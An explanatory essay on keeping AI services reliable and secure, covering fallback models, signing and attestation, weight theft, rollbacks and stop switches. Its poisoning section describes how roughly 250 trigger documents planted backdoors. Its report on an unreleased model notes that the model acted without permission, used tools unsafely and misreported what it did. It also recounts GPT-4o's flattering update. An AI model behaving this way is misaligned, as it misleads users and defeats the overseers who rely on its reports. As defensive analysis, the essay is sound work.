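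These identity tests have limits too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that harmless rounding differences can confuse simple comparisons. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize the test questions and send only those to the real model. A detected difference may also not matter. For example, a sensitive enough test would distinguish two services that differ in how often they give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" or "New York City", although both answers are right.

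### Which work tolerates a substitute?

Much everyday work doesn't need an equivalent backup model. Someone who wants a letter shortened or a page translated can read the result and ask again, and a slightly different style does little harm. A programmer with good automated tests can accept code that passes them, whichever model wrote it. In such cases, a somewhat weaker model is usually better than an error message, much as a generator that powers half a hospital is better than none.

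Other work depends on a particular model. Some search systems use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers, then look for documents whose numbers are close to those of the question. Numbers from different models aren't comparable, so a fallback would return irrelevant documents without reporting an error, unless the owner had already processed the whole collection with the second model. If a firm uses a model to score job applications and rejects everyone below 70, a switch to a stricter model at noon gives afternoon applicants a worse chance than morning ones. A hospital that tested and approved one model for a medical use can't assume that the approval covers another.

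An untested substitute model is also a poor choice for conversations with people in distress, since neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5-mini was safer throughout Keeman and Keeman's tests.

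## What happens if the model is altered or stolen?

In 2025, three bugs at Anthropic accidentally made some of Claude's answers worse. Someone can also change a model on purpose, and the service will still look healthy because the replicas keep running and answering every request. Redundancy doesn't help, since every replica receives the same change. A provider that can send a repaired model to all its regions within minutes can also spread a corrupted one that quickly.

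An attacker can change the weights themselves, the data that the model learns from, or the instructions that the model receives with each request.

### Poisoning the training data

Changing a model's finished weights requires access to the computers that store them, but poisoning its training data may not. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only when a request contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

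Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each had a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

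The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400. The team also fine-tuned an existing Llama model on examples in which it obeyed harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the amount of clean data rose a hundredfold.

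These experiments don't show that an outsider could corrupt ChatGPT or Claude this way. The largest model tested was about a fortieth the size of Reflection AI's Beam, and the backdoors were simple. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the further training developers do before releasing a model. In a separate test, training on more clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Still, a larger training set gives an attacker more places to plant documents, while the number needed seems to stay about the same.

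### One edit to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that an operator adds to every user's question. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said someone had edited the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

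xAI didn't mention any change to the weights, so a check of the weight files would have found nothing wrong. A second region would have given the same answers because it would have received the same prompt. But xAI fixed the prompt by restoring the earlier one, which is much easier than repairing poisoned weights.

xAI already required a review of such changes, but whoever made the edit got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised additional checks, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems miss, and open publication of its prompts. IT-Online reports that the public would be able to comment on every change. It was the second such incident in three months. In February, as The Decoder notes, xAI had blamed an earlier unauthorized change on a former OpenAI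 employee. All of these details come from xAI itself.

### What a signature proves

The basic defense against altered files is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single digit in the weights produces a completely different code. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how a company uses hashes to protect a model:

1. The producer calculates a hash for each of the model's files and lists them all in a manifest.
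2. It signs the manifest with a cryptographic key tied to its identity.
3. A machine that is about to load the model checks the signature, recalculates the hashes from its own disk and compares them with the manifest.
4. If any hash differs, the machine rejects the model.

The third step should come immediately before loading, because someone could alter a file after the download. Hashing Beam's terabyte would take over eight minutes on one processor core at two gigabytes a second, but 50 cores working on separate portions could finish in ten seconds. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced a tool that signs or verifies a model with a single command.

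A manifest also helps after a break-in. When intruders got into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had to check whether they had altered any of the models it hosts for others. It found no evidence of tampering, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If the company keeps a signed manifest where intruders can't reach it, anyone can repeat such a check by comparing hashes.

A signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since it was signed. If poisoned data created a backdoor during training, the provider signs the backdoored model and every region verifies it successfully. The same happens if an insider alters the weights before signing, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Signing the training data would extend the protection further back, but current methods can't efficiently tie signed data to the model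 trained on it, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025).

Signatures protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through prompt templates and settings files, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack.

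The signed file often isn't the one that runs. Many people download a compressed version of a model, which stores each weight in about four bits instead of 16, and these versions are usually made by someone other than the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how the files were made for someone else to reproduce them exactly. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four of the collections, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. Without an exact match, small differences in rounding can hide tampering. Their statistical test couldn't reliably detect random changes to fewer than about 0.2% of the weights, and it missed a carefully targeted edit. An AI company that compresses its own models can avoid this problem by signing the compressed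 file.

### Hardware that checks before it loads

A thief or saboteur who controls a server could skip the signature check. Attested hardware moves the check to a place that the server's owner doesn't control. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the provider sends the encrypted model to the data center. The processors produce a signed report, called an attestation, of what hardware and software is running. A separate service compares the report with an approved list and releases the key only if they match. The key decrypts the model inside a protected part of the machine, so the data center's operator can run the service but can't read the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt this approach.

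SecurityWeek reports that a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech got around attestation by putting a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracting the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can run AI work without the protections while the machine still appears to have them. The attack requires physical access, so it matters most in buildings that the model's owner doesn't run. Like a signature, attestation also can't detect a backdoor in the model, because it only confirms which model a machine loaded.

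*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that most serving runs without such protection, and puts the added delay at 10% to 20%. When a model is spread over many machines, one unprotected machine is enough to expose it.

### Approving and testing changes

Protecting the model from insiders who are allowed to change it requires a different control, called separate approval. Software blocks any change to the weights, prompt or settings until a second person agrees to it, so one person can't corrupt the service alone. This fails if the two work together, if the reviewer approves without reading, or if someone bypasses the software, as happened at xAI. A reviewer also can't read a whole training set. Reading the training text of Souly and colleagues' largest model at 300 words a minute without a break would take one person more than 1,200 years.

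Continuous evaluation can catch changes that the earlier checks miss. The provider regularly sends test questions along the same route as customers' requests and grades a sample of real answers. If a change spoils one answer in 100, a random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. This monitoring should have caught Grok's behavior quickly, because it showed up in replies to ordinary questions.

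Testing probably wouldn't catch a backdoor, because a poisoned model can pass every test until an attacker uses the trigger. If the trigger is ten random letters and digits, there are about 840 quadrillion possibilities, and trying a billion a day would take over two million years. Developers can also search the training data for suspicious documents or examine the model for signs of a hidden trigger, but Souly and colleagues think both methods need more research.

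### Contaminated water in Walkerton

Drinking water is a closer parallel to this problem than electricity, because water can arrive at full pressure and still make people ill, so utilities have to monitor its quality separately from its pressure.

Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, drew its water from three wells. In May 2000, after five days of heavy rain, bacteria from cattle manure on a nearby farm got into Well 5, and the pump kept supplying the town. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill, according to O'Connor's *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002).

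The operators should have measured the chlorine residual every day. The residual is the disinfectant left in the water after treatment, and if it disappears, something in the water is using it up. For more than 20 years they had skipped the measurement on most days and written invented figures in the log. Nobody measured it at Well 5 on 13 or 14 May, when contaminated water was very likely already entering the pipes. O'Connor concluded that daily measurements would very probably have limited the outbreak, and that continuous automatic monitors would have prevented it. They would have sounded an alarm and very probably shut off the well, since the town had two other wells.

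One of those other wells, Well 7, was not fit to take over. On 15 May the general manager switched it on, learned that it had no working chlorinator, and let it pump untreated water until noon on 19 May. Well 7 was not the source of the illness, but it kept the taps running with water of a lower standard, and nobody told the people drinking it. An AI company does something similar when it switches users to an untested fallback model without telling them.

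The warning came late because the people running the water system controlled the information about it. On 17 May an outside laboratory told the general manager that samples contained *E. coli*. The laboratory didn't tell the health authorities, and no regulation required it to. When health officials asked about the water on 19 May, the manager told them it was okay. The officials advised the town to boil its water only on 21 May, after a hospital had confirmed an *E. coli* infection in a patient. O'Connor estimated that an honest answer on 19 May would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

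AI services are harder to test than water. Water utilities have a list of known contaminants with legal limits, and a laboratory can test for *E. coli* in about a day. No comparable list exists for the ways a model can be wrong. Contaminated water also endangers everyone who drinks it, so doctors notice a cluster of illness. A backdoor could be harder to notice because it might affect only the few requests that contain its trigger.

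### Twenty-four hours to warn the public

American water utilities must tell their customers about contamination. The federal rule, *Public Notification of Drinking Water Violations* (eCFR, 2000), divides these warnings into three tiers.

| Tier | Typical cause | Deadline after the utility learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *E. coli* in the pipes, an outbreak of disease, or a serious breakdown in treatment | 24 hours |
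| 2 | Other breaches of the limits that could seriously affect health | 30 days |
| 3 | Most failures to monitor or to test properly | One year |

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, cut the deadline for the most urgent warnings from 72 hours when it revised the rule in 2000. A utility has to choose a method that will reach everyone it serves, such as broadcasting, posting notices or delivering them by hand. The notice has to describe the problem, who is at risk and when the utility expects to fix it, and advise people whether to use other water.

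The deadlines start when the utility learns of a problem, so on their own they would let a utility avoid warning anyone by never testing its water. The rule therefore also treats a failure to monitor as a violation that the utility must report to its customers. If a sample tests positive for the broader group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, and the utility then fails to test for *E. coli*, that failure alone can require a warning within 24 hours.

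xAI published its explanation on the evening after the Grok edit, more than a day and a half after the change. Anthropic's public notice of 9 September 2025 came about five weeks after the first of its three bugs appeared. Anthropic spent much of that time not knowing what was wrong, so a water-style deadline would have started late, and the larger failure was in monitoring.

### A copy that nobody can recall

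Stealing a model's weights leaves the original running, so the owner may not notice, whereas a stolen generator leaves an obvious gap. The thief can also make as many copies of the model as there are computers to run them, while a stolen generator can supply only one place. A provider can cancel a stolen password, but it can't switch off or update a stolen model, and the thief can use it without the provider's restrictions or monitoring.

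Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, according to a report by RAND (2024), an American research organization. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It says that once a model is public, securing any particular copy has no value.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and recommended that AI companies keep every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and let fewer people have access. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance a year of stealing the weights or losing their password to a thief, the yearly risk is 9.5% with 100 people and 2% with 20. RAND also judged that no company could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. RAND sorts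 defenses into five security levels, and the fifth is meant to withstand a determined state. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were between the second and third levels.

Serving customers exposes the weights more than training does. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Jain and colleagues point out that a finished model stays the same and sits in the memory of rented machines in many places, so a thief can collect it piece by piece. They cite an attack that reconstructed a complete neural network by recording the traffic between a server's main processor and its GPU. Their own defense scrambles how the weights lie in memory, with little loss of speed. It is meant to make theft harder, but it doesn't work against someone who controls the server's operating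 system.

Larger weights take longer to steal, but heavy user traffic gives a thief more outgoing data to hide them in, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Suppose a thief has taken over a service that sends out 900 answers a second, each about 2,000 bytes long. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, the thief could copy Beam's terabyte of weights in 13 minutes. If the provider limits outgoing data to the volume of its normal answers, the theft takes at least 6.4 days, even if the thief replaces every answer with stolen data. If the thief hides data in only 1% of the traffic, it takes about 21 months.

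Limiting how fast data can leave a site makes failover harder, because the provider can't send the weights from that site to an empty region in a few minutes. It has to place a copy in the spare region beforehand, and that copy needs guarding too.

Competitors can also imitate a model without its weights by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it produces an approximate copy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six China-based firms did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The risk depends on who can send requests and how many, not on how many sites hold the weights.

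### More sites, more exposure

Redundancy and secrecy pull in opposite directions. A service with several sites goes down only if all of them fail, but a thief needs to break into only one. If each site has a chance p of losing the weights in a year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance that at least one of n sites loses them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the table, p is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The downtime column uses the figures from the earlier example of backup power supplies (each down 0.1% of the time, with 5% of that downtime shared) and assumes that any one site can handle all the traffic. The last column shows the risk of theft if half of each site's 1% risk comes from a weakness that exposes every site at once, such as a flaw in their shared software.

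| Sites holding the weights | Yearly time with no site working | Chance of theft in a year, independent break-ins | Chance of theft, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 26.8 minutes | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 26.3 minutes | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 26.3 minutes | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 26.3 minutes | 9.6% | 5.4% |

The second site removes nearly all the avoidable downtime, while later ones remove very little and still add to the risk of theft. Suppose an hour of total outage costs the provider $1 million. If break-ins at different sites are independent, the second site saves about $8.3 million a year and adds one percentage point to the chance of theft, so it is worth having if a theft would cost less than about $840 million. The third site saves 28 seconds a year, or about $8,000, and is worth having only if a theft would cost less than about $800,000. A provider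 should also count the harm a stolen model could do to other people, which might be far larger than its own loss.

Weaknesses shared across sites make backups less useful. But for a given risk of theft at each site, they also mean that extra sites add less to the overall risk of theft, because a thief who can exploit the shared flaw can steal the weights however many sites there are.

The calculation leaves out the main reason providers use many sites, which is that no single site has enough chips and power. Spreading the traffic also has one security benefit. If three equal sites share the traffic, each sends out a third as many answers as a single site would, so the provider can set a tighter limit on each site's outgoing data. A thief at one site would then need at least 19 days to remove the weights, instead of 6.4.

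A provider that needs many sites can keep its most capable model at a few well-guarded ones and run an older model at the others. During an outage, some users would then get the older model, which would behave differently. The provider can also store an encrypted copy of the model in a spare region and release the key only when that region has to take over, so a thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it. The service that releases the key has to work during the outage, so the provider needs a backup for it and must guard that backup as closely as the weights.

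## When should a service stop rather than switch over?

Moving users to another copy of a corrupted model spreads the fault, so an operator sometimes has to stop a service instead of switching it over. Engineers begin with the safe state, the condition a system should move to when something is wrong. A fail-safe system becomes harmless by stopping. For example, a railway signal that turns red when its electronics fail delays trains but doesn't endanger them. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a failure because stopping is dangerous, as it would be for an airliner's flight controls in mid-air.

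### A reactor needs both

TICAP, a US industry project on reactor licensing, lists three basic safety functions for a nuclear reactor: controlling heat generation, removing heat and retaining radioactive material. Stopping the chain reaction stops most of the heat generation, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. A reactor that makes 3,000 MW of heat at full power still makes about 200 MW just after it stops, 45 MW an hour later and 12 MW after a day. A safe shutdown therefore has to stop the reaction and keep the cooling running.

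The US design criteria for nuclear plants, in *10 CFR 50 App A*, require the protection system, which stops the reaction, to fail into a safe state if it loses power. The system that removes leftover heat must instead keep working despite any single failure, even without the grid.

At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, all three running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel melted because the cooling failed. A fail-safe design contributed at unit 1. The designers had made its isolation condenser's valves close if their control circuits lost power, in case a pipe had broken. Closing the valves would limit a leak, but the reactor needed the condenser for cooling.

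### Which parts of an AI service can stop?

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes how the company, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, decided when each of its critical products should stop or keep running after two outages in late 2025. A product that receives unreadable settings keeps using the last ones that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has none, it either "fails open" and passes traffic with reduced functionality, or "fails closed" and refuses it. The classifier that spots automated visitors now fails open, because letting in some bots is better than blocking everyone.

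An AI provider could divide its service in the same way:

| Function | When something is wrong | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in, saved conversations and files | Keep running | People need their work even if every model is off |
| Logs and public notices | Keep running | Engineers need evidence and users need warning |
| The controls that switch models off | Keep running | Without them, nobody can stop anything else |
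| The filter that blocks dangerous requests | If it fails, stop the requests it screens | Unscreened answers could do serious harm |
| Any one version of a model | Stop | An earlier version can usually take over |
| Tools that change files, send messages or spend money | Stop | Their effects remain after the fault is fixed |

A provider can also stop part of what a model does. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the service notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks some harmless coding requests, which then go to the weaker model unnecessarily.

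### How failover brings a fault back

Systems that keep a service running replace a stopped replica as if it had failed. If an engineer shuts down a faulty replica, a control plane set to keep ten running starts another with the same weights. If engineers remove a bad model from Virginia, the load balancer may send its users to Oregon, where the model is still running. A standby region that was off during the removal may start up with the old settings. In AWS's outage of October 2025, a slow program put an outdated address list back into use, and an outdated list of approved models could return in the same way.

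To stop a version, an engineer has to change the record of what should be running as well as the machines. One standard tool is a lease, a permission that expires unless the control plane renews it. With one-hour leases, a region that loses contact with the control plane stops serving a withdrawn model within an hour. But if the control plane fails, every good model also stops within an hour. Day-long leases would outlast most such failures but could leave a bad version running for a day. Short leases suit tools that change files, while models that only answer questions can use longer ones.

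### Rollback as failover to an earlier version

Rollback works like failover, except that the service switches to an earlier version of the software or model instead of to a backup elsewhere. Failover usually starts when a broken machine misses a health check, but a person usually has to notice that a model is behaving badly and decide to roll it back.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company monitored feedback from users and staff over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version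 back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People often approve of agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

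OpenAI's tests missed this for related reasons. The model did well on the standard test questions, but none of them tested for flattery. In a trial with a small group of users, people seemed to like the new version, but the trial measured success partly by the same thumbs-up ratings. The training and the test therefore shared a weakness, like two generators with the same faulty controller. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to let behavior problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment.

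OpenAI's only explanation for taking a day to restore the old weights was that it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. In general, the speed of a rollback depends on spare capacity, because each replica has to leave service while it loads the old weights. If each batch of replicas needs an hour to load and pass its checks, a provider with 5% more replicas than it needs can swap only about 5% of them at a time, so the rollback takes about 20 hours. With 25% more than it needs, it can swap a fifth at a time and finish in five hours.

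Rolling back a setting is much quicker, but someone still has to find the fault. Anthropic gives dates for three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. The company took four days to undo an instruction to keep answers short, 15 to fix a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and 34 to reverse a cut in the default amount of reasoning, which was meant to make answers faster. Internal tests of the cut had shown only a slight loss of quality, and most users never changed the default back, although many complained. Anthropic now plans soak periods for such changes, running a new version for a while before releasing it to everyone.

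### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A provider may also have to withdraw a model from all its users at once. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

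9to5Mac reports that new sessions in Claude's apps started on another model, while Fable 5 sessions already under way ended with an error. Other companies' software also got an error. An error is more disruptive than a silent switch, but it lets a developer choose and test a replacement instead of discovering later that a different model has been finishing the work.

IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces an AWS notice saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. After the government lifted the order, Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to partner clouds soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Amazon's platform had also been the last to receive the fix for Anthropic's 2025 routing bug. A provider that relies on partners should therefore agree with them in advance how quickly they must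 stop a model and how quickly they must update one.

A publisher cannot recall openly released weights, just as it cannot recall stolen ones. Commenting on the GPT-4o affair, the podcast host Paul Roetzer said that with an open-source model "you can't roll these things back", as Marketing AI Institute reports. The publisher can delete the download page, release a repaired version and ask hosting companies to switch. But it has no list of who holds copies, whereas a carmaker can write to the registered owners of a faulty car. Any testing that might stop an open model's release therefore has to happen beforehand.

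The same permanence protects users from being cut off. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that firms need a fallback in case a model disappears with 48 hours' notice or less. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model and the machines to run it avoids that risk, though they may have to accept a weaker model.

### A hospital and a coding agent

Whether to stop depends on who is harmed by an hour without the service and who is harmed by an hour of wrong output. If D is the harm from an hour off, W is the harm from an hour of wrong output, and p is the chance that a suspected fault is real, then stopping is better when

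p × W > D

An operator can stop a service without proof of a fault. If wrong output is fifty times as harmful as an outage, a 2% chance of a fault is enough to justify stopping.

Suppose an emergency department uses an assistant that reads patients' symptoms and suggests who should be seen first. Twelve patients arrive each hour, two of them urgent, and a nurse needs four minutes for each patient with the assistant and seven without it. A faulty update makes the assistant rate one urgent patient in four as routine, and the nurse catches half of these mistakes. The hospital then leaves an urgent patient waiting every four hours on average, and nobody knows because the screen looks normal. If a suspected fault has only a 5% chance of being real, continuing to use the assistant would still leave an average of one urgent patient waiting for every 80 hours of use. Stopping it for those 80 hours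 would add 48 hours of nursing time, which most hospitals would gladly accept.

But switching the assistant off is safe only if the nurses can cope. One nurse who takes seven minutes per patient sees fewer than nine an hour, so the queue grows by more than three patients an hour, and some of those may be urgent. The hospital needs a second nurse it can call, and both must still know how to triage without the assistant. If the hospital has cut the staff needed for manual triage, it can no longer safely stop the assistant. An earlier version of the assistant could fill the gap if the hospital had approved it and kept it available.

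Suppose a model works as a coding agent, editing a company's software and changing its live systems. Stopping it for an hour would delay the programmers and usually harm nobody else, but an hour of bad changes could delete customers' records or break a payment system, and the damage would remain after the agent had stopped. If 100 copies each made ten changes an hour, a person who spent ten minutes checking each change would need about 167 hours to review one hour's work.

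OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). It also didn't always tell users accurately what it had done. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that someone using an agent needs to know whether its account of its actions is reliable. A company that has to clean up after an agent should therefore work from its own logs, not the agent's summary. Cancelling a release is also far less disruptive than a recall, because no customer depends on the model yet.

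The safe state for an agent is usually to lose its write access but keep reading files and answering questions. Cutting it off mid-task can also do damage. If an agent stops after moving 400,000 of a million customer records, the company has two incomplete databases. Companies can prepare for this by having the agent work in small steps, each of which the system completes or undoes before the agent stops.

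### The case against an easy switch

Critics of easy stopping point out that a stop switch can itself fail, and that it reaches every replica at once. On 5 December 2025, for example, Cloudflare engineers were raising a size limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch. They had used the switch safely before, but never on that type of rule, and it exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. The change reached the whole network within seconds. For about 25 minutes, the affected customers' websites, which accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled, returned errors (Cloudflare, 2025). *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), on the blog Surfing Complexity, describes the outage as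 a case of harm from a system designed to improve reliability.

Cloudflare now releases most changes to its settings in stages. An emergency stop can't always wait for a staged release, but engineers can test its switch in advance on each kind of thing it might have to stop. A related rule in the US reactor criteria requires that firefighting systems not significantly impair safety if they go off by accident. By the same logic, a switch that stops a model shouldn't also disable sign-in or access to users' saved work.

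An intruder or a disgruntled employee could also abuse a stop for sabotage or blackmail, and a government could use it to pressure a company or another country. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a US memorandum from early June 2026 saying that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A week later, the government made Anthropic disable a system on which allied governments depended. The French politician Bruno Retailleau said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

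Without a stop switch, a faulty model would keep running, so the usual way to reduce wrongful stops is to share control of the switch. Suppose 20 people can each stop the service alone, and each has a 1% chance a year of doing so wrongly or losing their password to an attacker. The chance of at least one wrongful stop is about 18% a year. If two people must agree, the chance that at least two of the 20 make a mistake or lose their password in the same year is about 1.7%, and both failures would also have to happen at the same time to cause a wrongful stop. These figures assume the failures are independent, so they don't cover a single fake message that fools two people.

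Requiring two people to agree delays a stop that is needed. If each person on call answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, two people will both answer in that time 81% of the time, while at least two out of three will do so 97% of the time. A provider could also let one person take small, reversible steps, such as suspending write access or rolling back one region, and require two for a worldwide stop. Restarting a model after a safety stop should also require two people, because the pressure to restore service is strongest then.

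Sharing control between a company and a government is harder. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a law with a transparent process. It also argues that a narrow flaw shouldn't justify a recall, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold, but the government's letter gave no specifics, so customers couldn't judge how likely another order was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. It would consider how much an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack become possible, how easy they are to carry out, and how easily others could find the method. An agreed scale would let a provider and a regulator decide before an incident which ratings justify a stop.

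None of these controls helps a hospital once its assistant has stopped working. The hospital then depends on staff doing the work manually, and staff lose skills they don't use. Cloudflare found that its engineers relied on tools that ran on the network they might have to repair, so it built emergency access to 18 key services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 people in April 2026. A hospital could rehearse by running one shift a month without the assistant and timing how long patients wait.

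## Which utility reliability standards carry over to AI?

NERC's mandatory standards require American grid operators to rehearse their emergency tools, and regulators can fine anyone who ignores the standards. Cloudflare rehearses its own tools voluntarily, and nobody has written comparable standards for AI services. The utilities' rules are an obvious place to start, but regulators wrote them for a particular kind of business.

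An electric utility sells an interchangeable product, since a kilowatt-hour from one power station is as good as one from another. Its engineers can list the components that might fail. It has a legal duty to serve everyone in its area, and regulators let it recover the cost of spare equipment through customers' bills. The table shows how well the main standards apply to AI serving and training.

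| Standard | What it assumes | Does AI serving fit? | Does AI training fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 planning | A known list of components | Partly. A provider can list its servers, databases and suppliers, but one bad update can reach them all | Rarely. Most runs stop when one server fails |
| Reserve for the largest single loss | Spare supply from any source will do | Yes, if the spare chips can run the same model | A few standby servers are enough |
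| Adequacy target of 0.1 day a year | Slow growth in demand, and a duty to meet it | No | No. A run can wait |
| Tested backup control center | Control equipment separate from what it controls | Yes, but the two-hour limit is too slow | Yes |
| Restoration drills | A known order for restarting | Yes, once engineers have worked out the order | Yes, and most runs get constant practice |
| Independent circuits for emergency calls | Any circuit can carry any call | Yes for power and networks, less so for models | Little need |
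| Outage reporting | The operator can count who lost service | Yes | Little public interest |
| Quality monitoring with public notice | A list of contaminants with legal limits | Monitoring and notice fit, but no such list exists | Developers can check data and test the finished model |

### Listing what can fail

Grid planners can simulate the loss of every line and transformer because electricity follows known physics. An AI provider can list what might fail, including each database copy, network switch, sign-in service, cloud supplier and region. But it can't calculate the effect of each failure as reliably, since that may depend on how thousands of customers' apps retry their requests. Its engineers have to switch off the real component to see what happens. Netflix made this routine more than a decade ago with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's own servers at random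 during working hours.

Live tests limit how far a provider can go beyond N-1. If it lists 40 shared components and each test takes half an hour, testing them one at a time takes 20 hours, and testing all 780 pairs takes 390 hours. Each test also puts customers at some risk. Grid planners can study far more combinations on a computer.

Besides equipment, the list would need to include the model's weights, prompt and settings. Since replicas share these, a planner should treat each of the three as a single component whose backup is an earlier version.

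NERC's practice of allowing more damage for more severe failures carries over well. A provider could decide that losing one database copy must not affect anyone, losing a region may postpone batch work, and losing a second region may cut off free accounts. This would settle in advance whom to refuse, a problem OpenAI's engineers had to manage during the February 2026 shortage.

### How much capacity is enough?

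The electricity industry's target of one day in ten years is useful because demand usually grows slowly. If demand grows 2% a year, a 15% margin lasts about seven years, long enough to build a power station. On Microsoft's model-serving platform, the volume of generated text grew about 27% in one quarter of 2025. At that pace, the same margin would last less than eight weeks.

An AI company can also reduce demand whenever it likes, by lowering usage limits or closing sign-ups. A utility that did this would break its duty to serve. Without that duty, an adequacy target has no fixed baseline of demand, and a provider could meet it by turning away more people.

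The target would make sense for capacity that a provider has promised to particular customers. A provider that has sold 1,000 requests a second of reserved capacity can calculate how many days a year it will probably fall short. A horizon of weeks would suit AI better than ten years. Electricity regulators have started to add shorter horizons too. A NERC standard on near-term energy assessments will take effect in the Canadian province of New Brunswick in October 2027, according to the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards*.

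### Backup controls and cold starts

The NERC standard allows grid operators two hours to move to their backup control center. An AI service with 99.95% availability can be down for only 4.4 hours a year, so a two-hour move could use up nearly half of that if the service stopped during it. The other parts of the standard fit AI well. An AI provider's two control planes shouldn't depend on each other, and engineers should run the service from the backup at least once a year. They should also check that the backup has the current list of withdrawn models.

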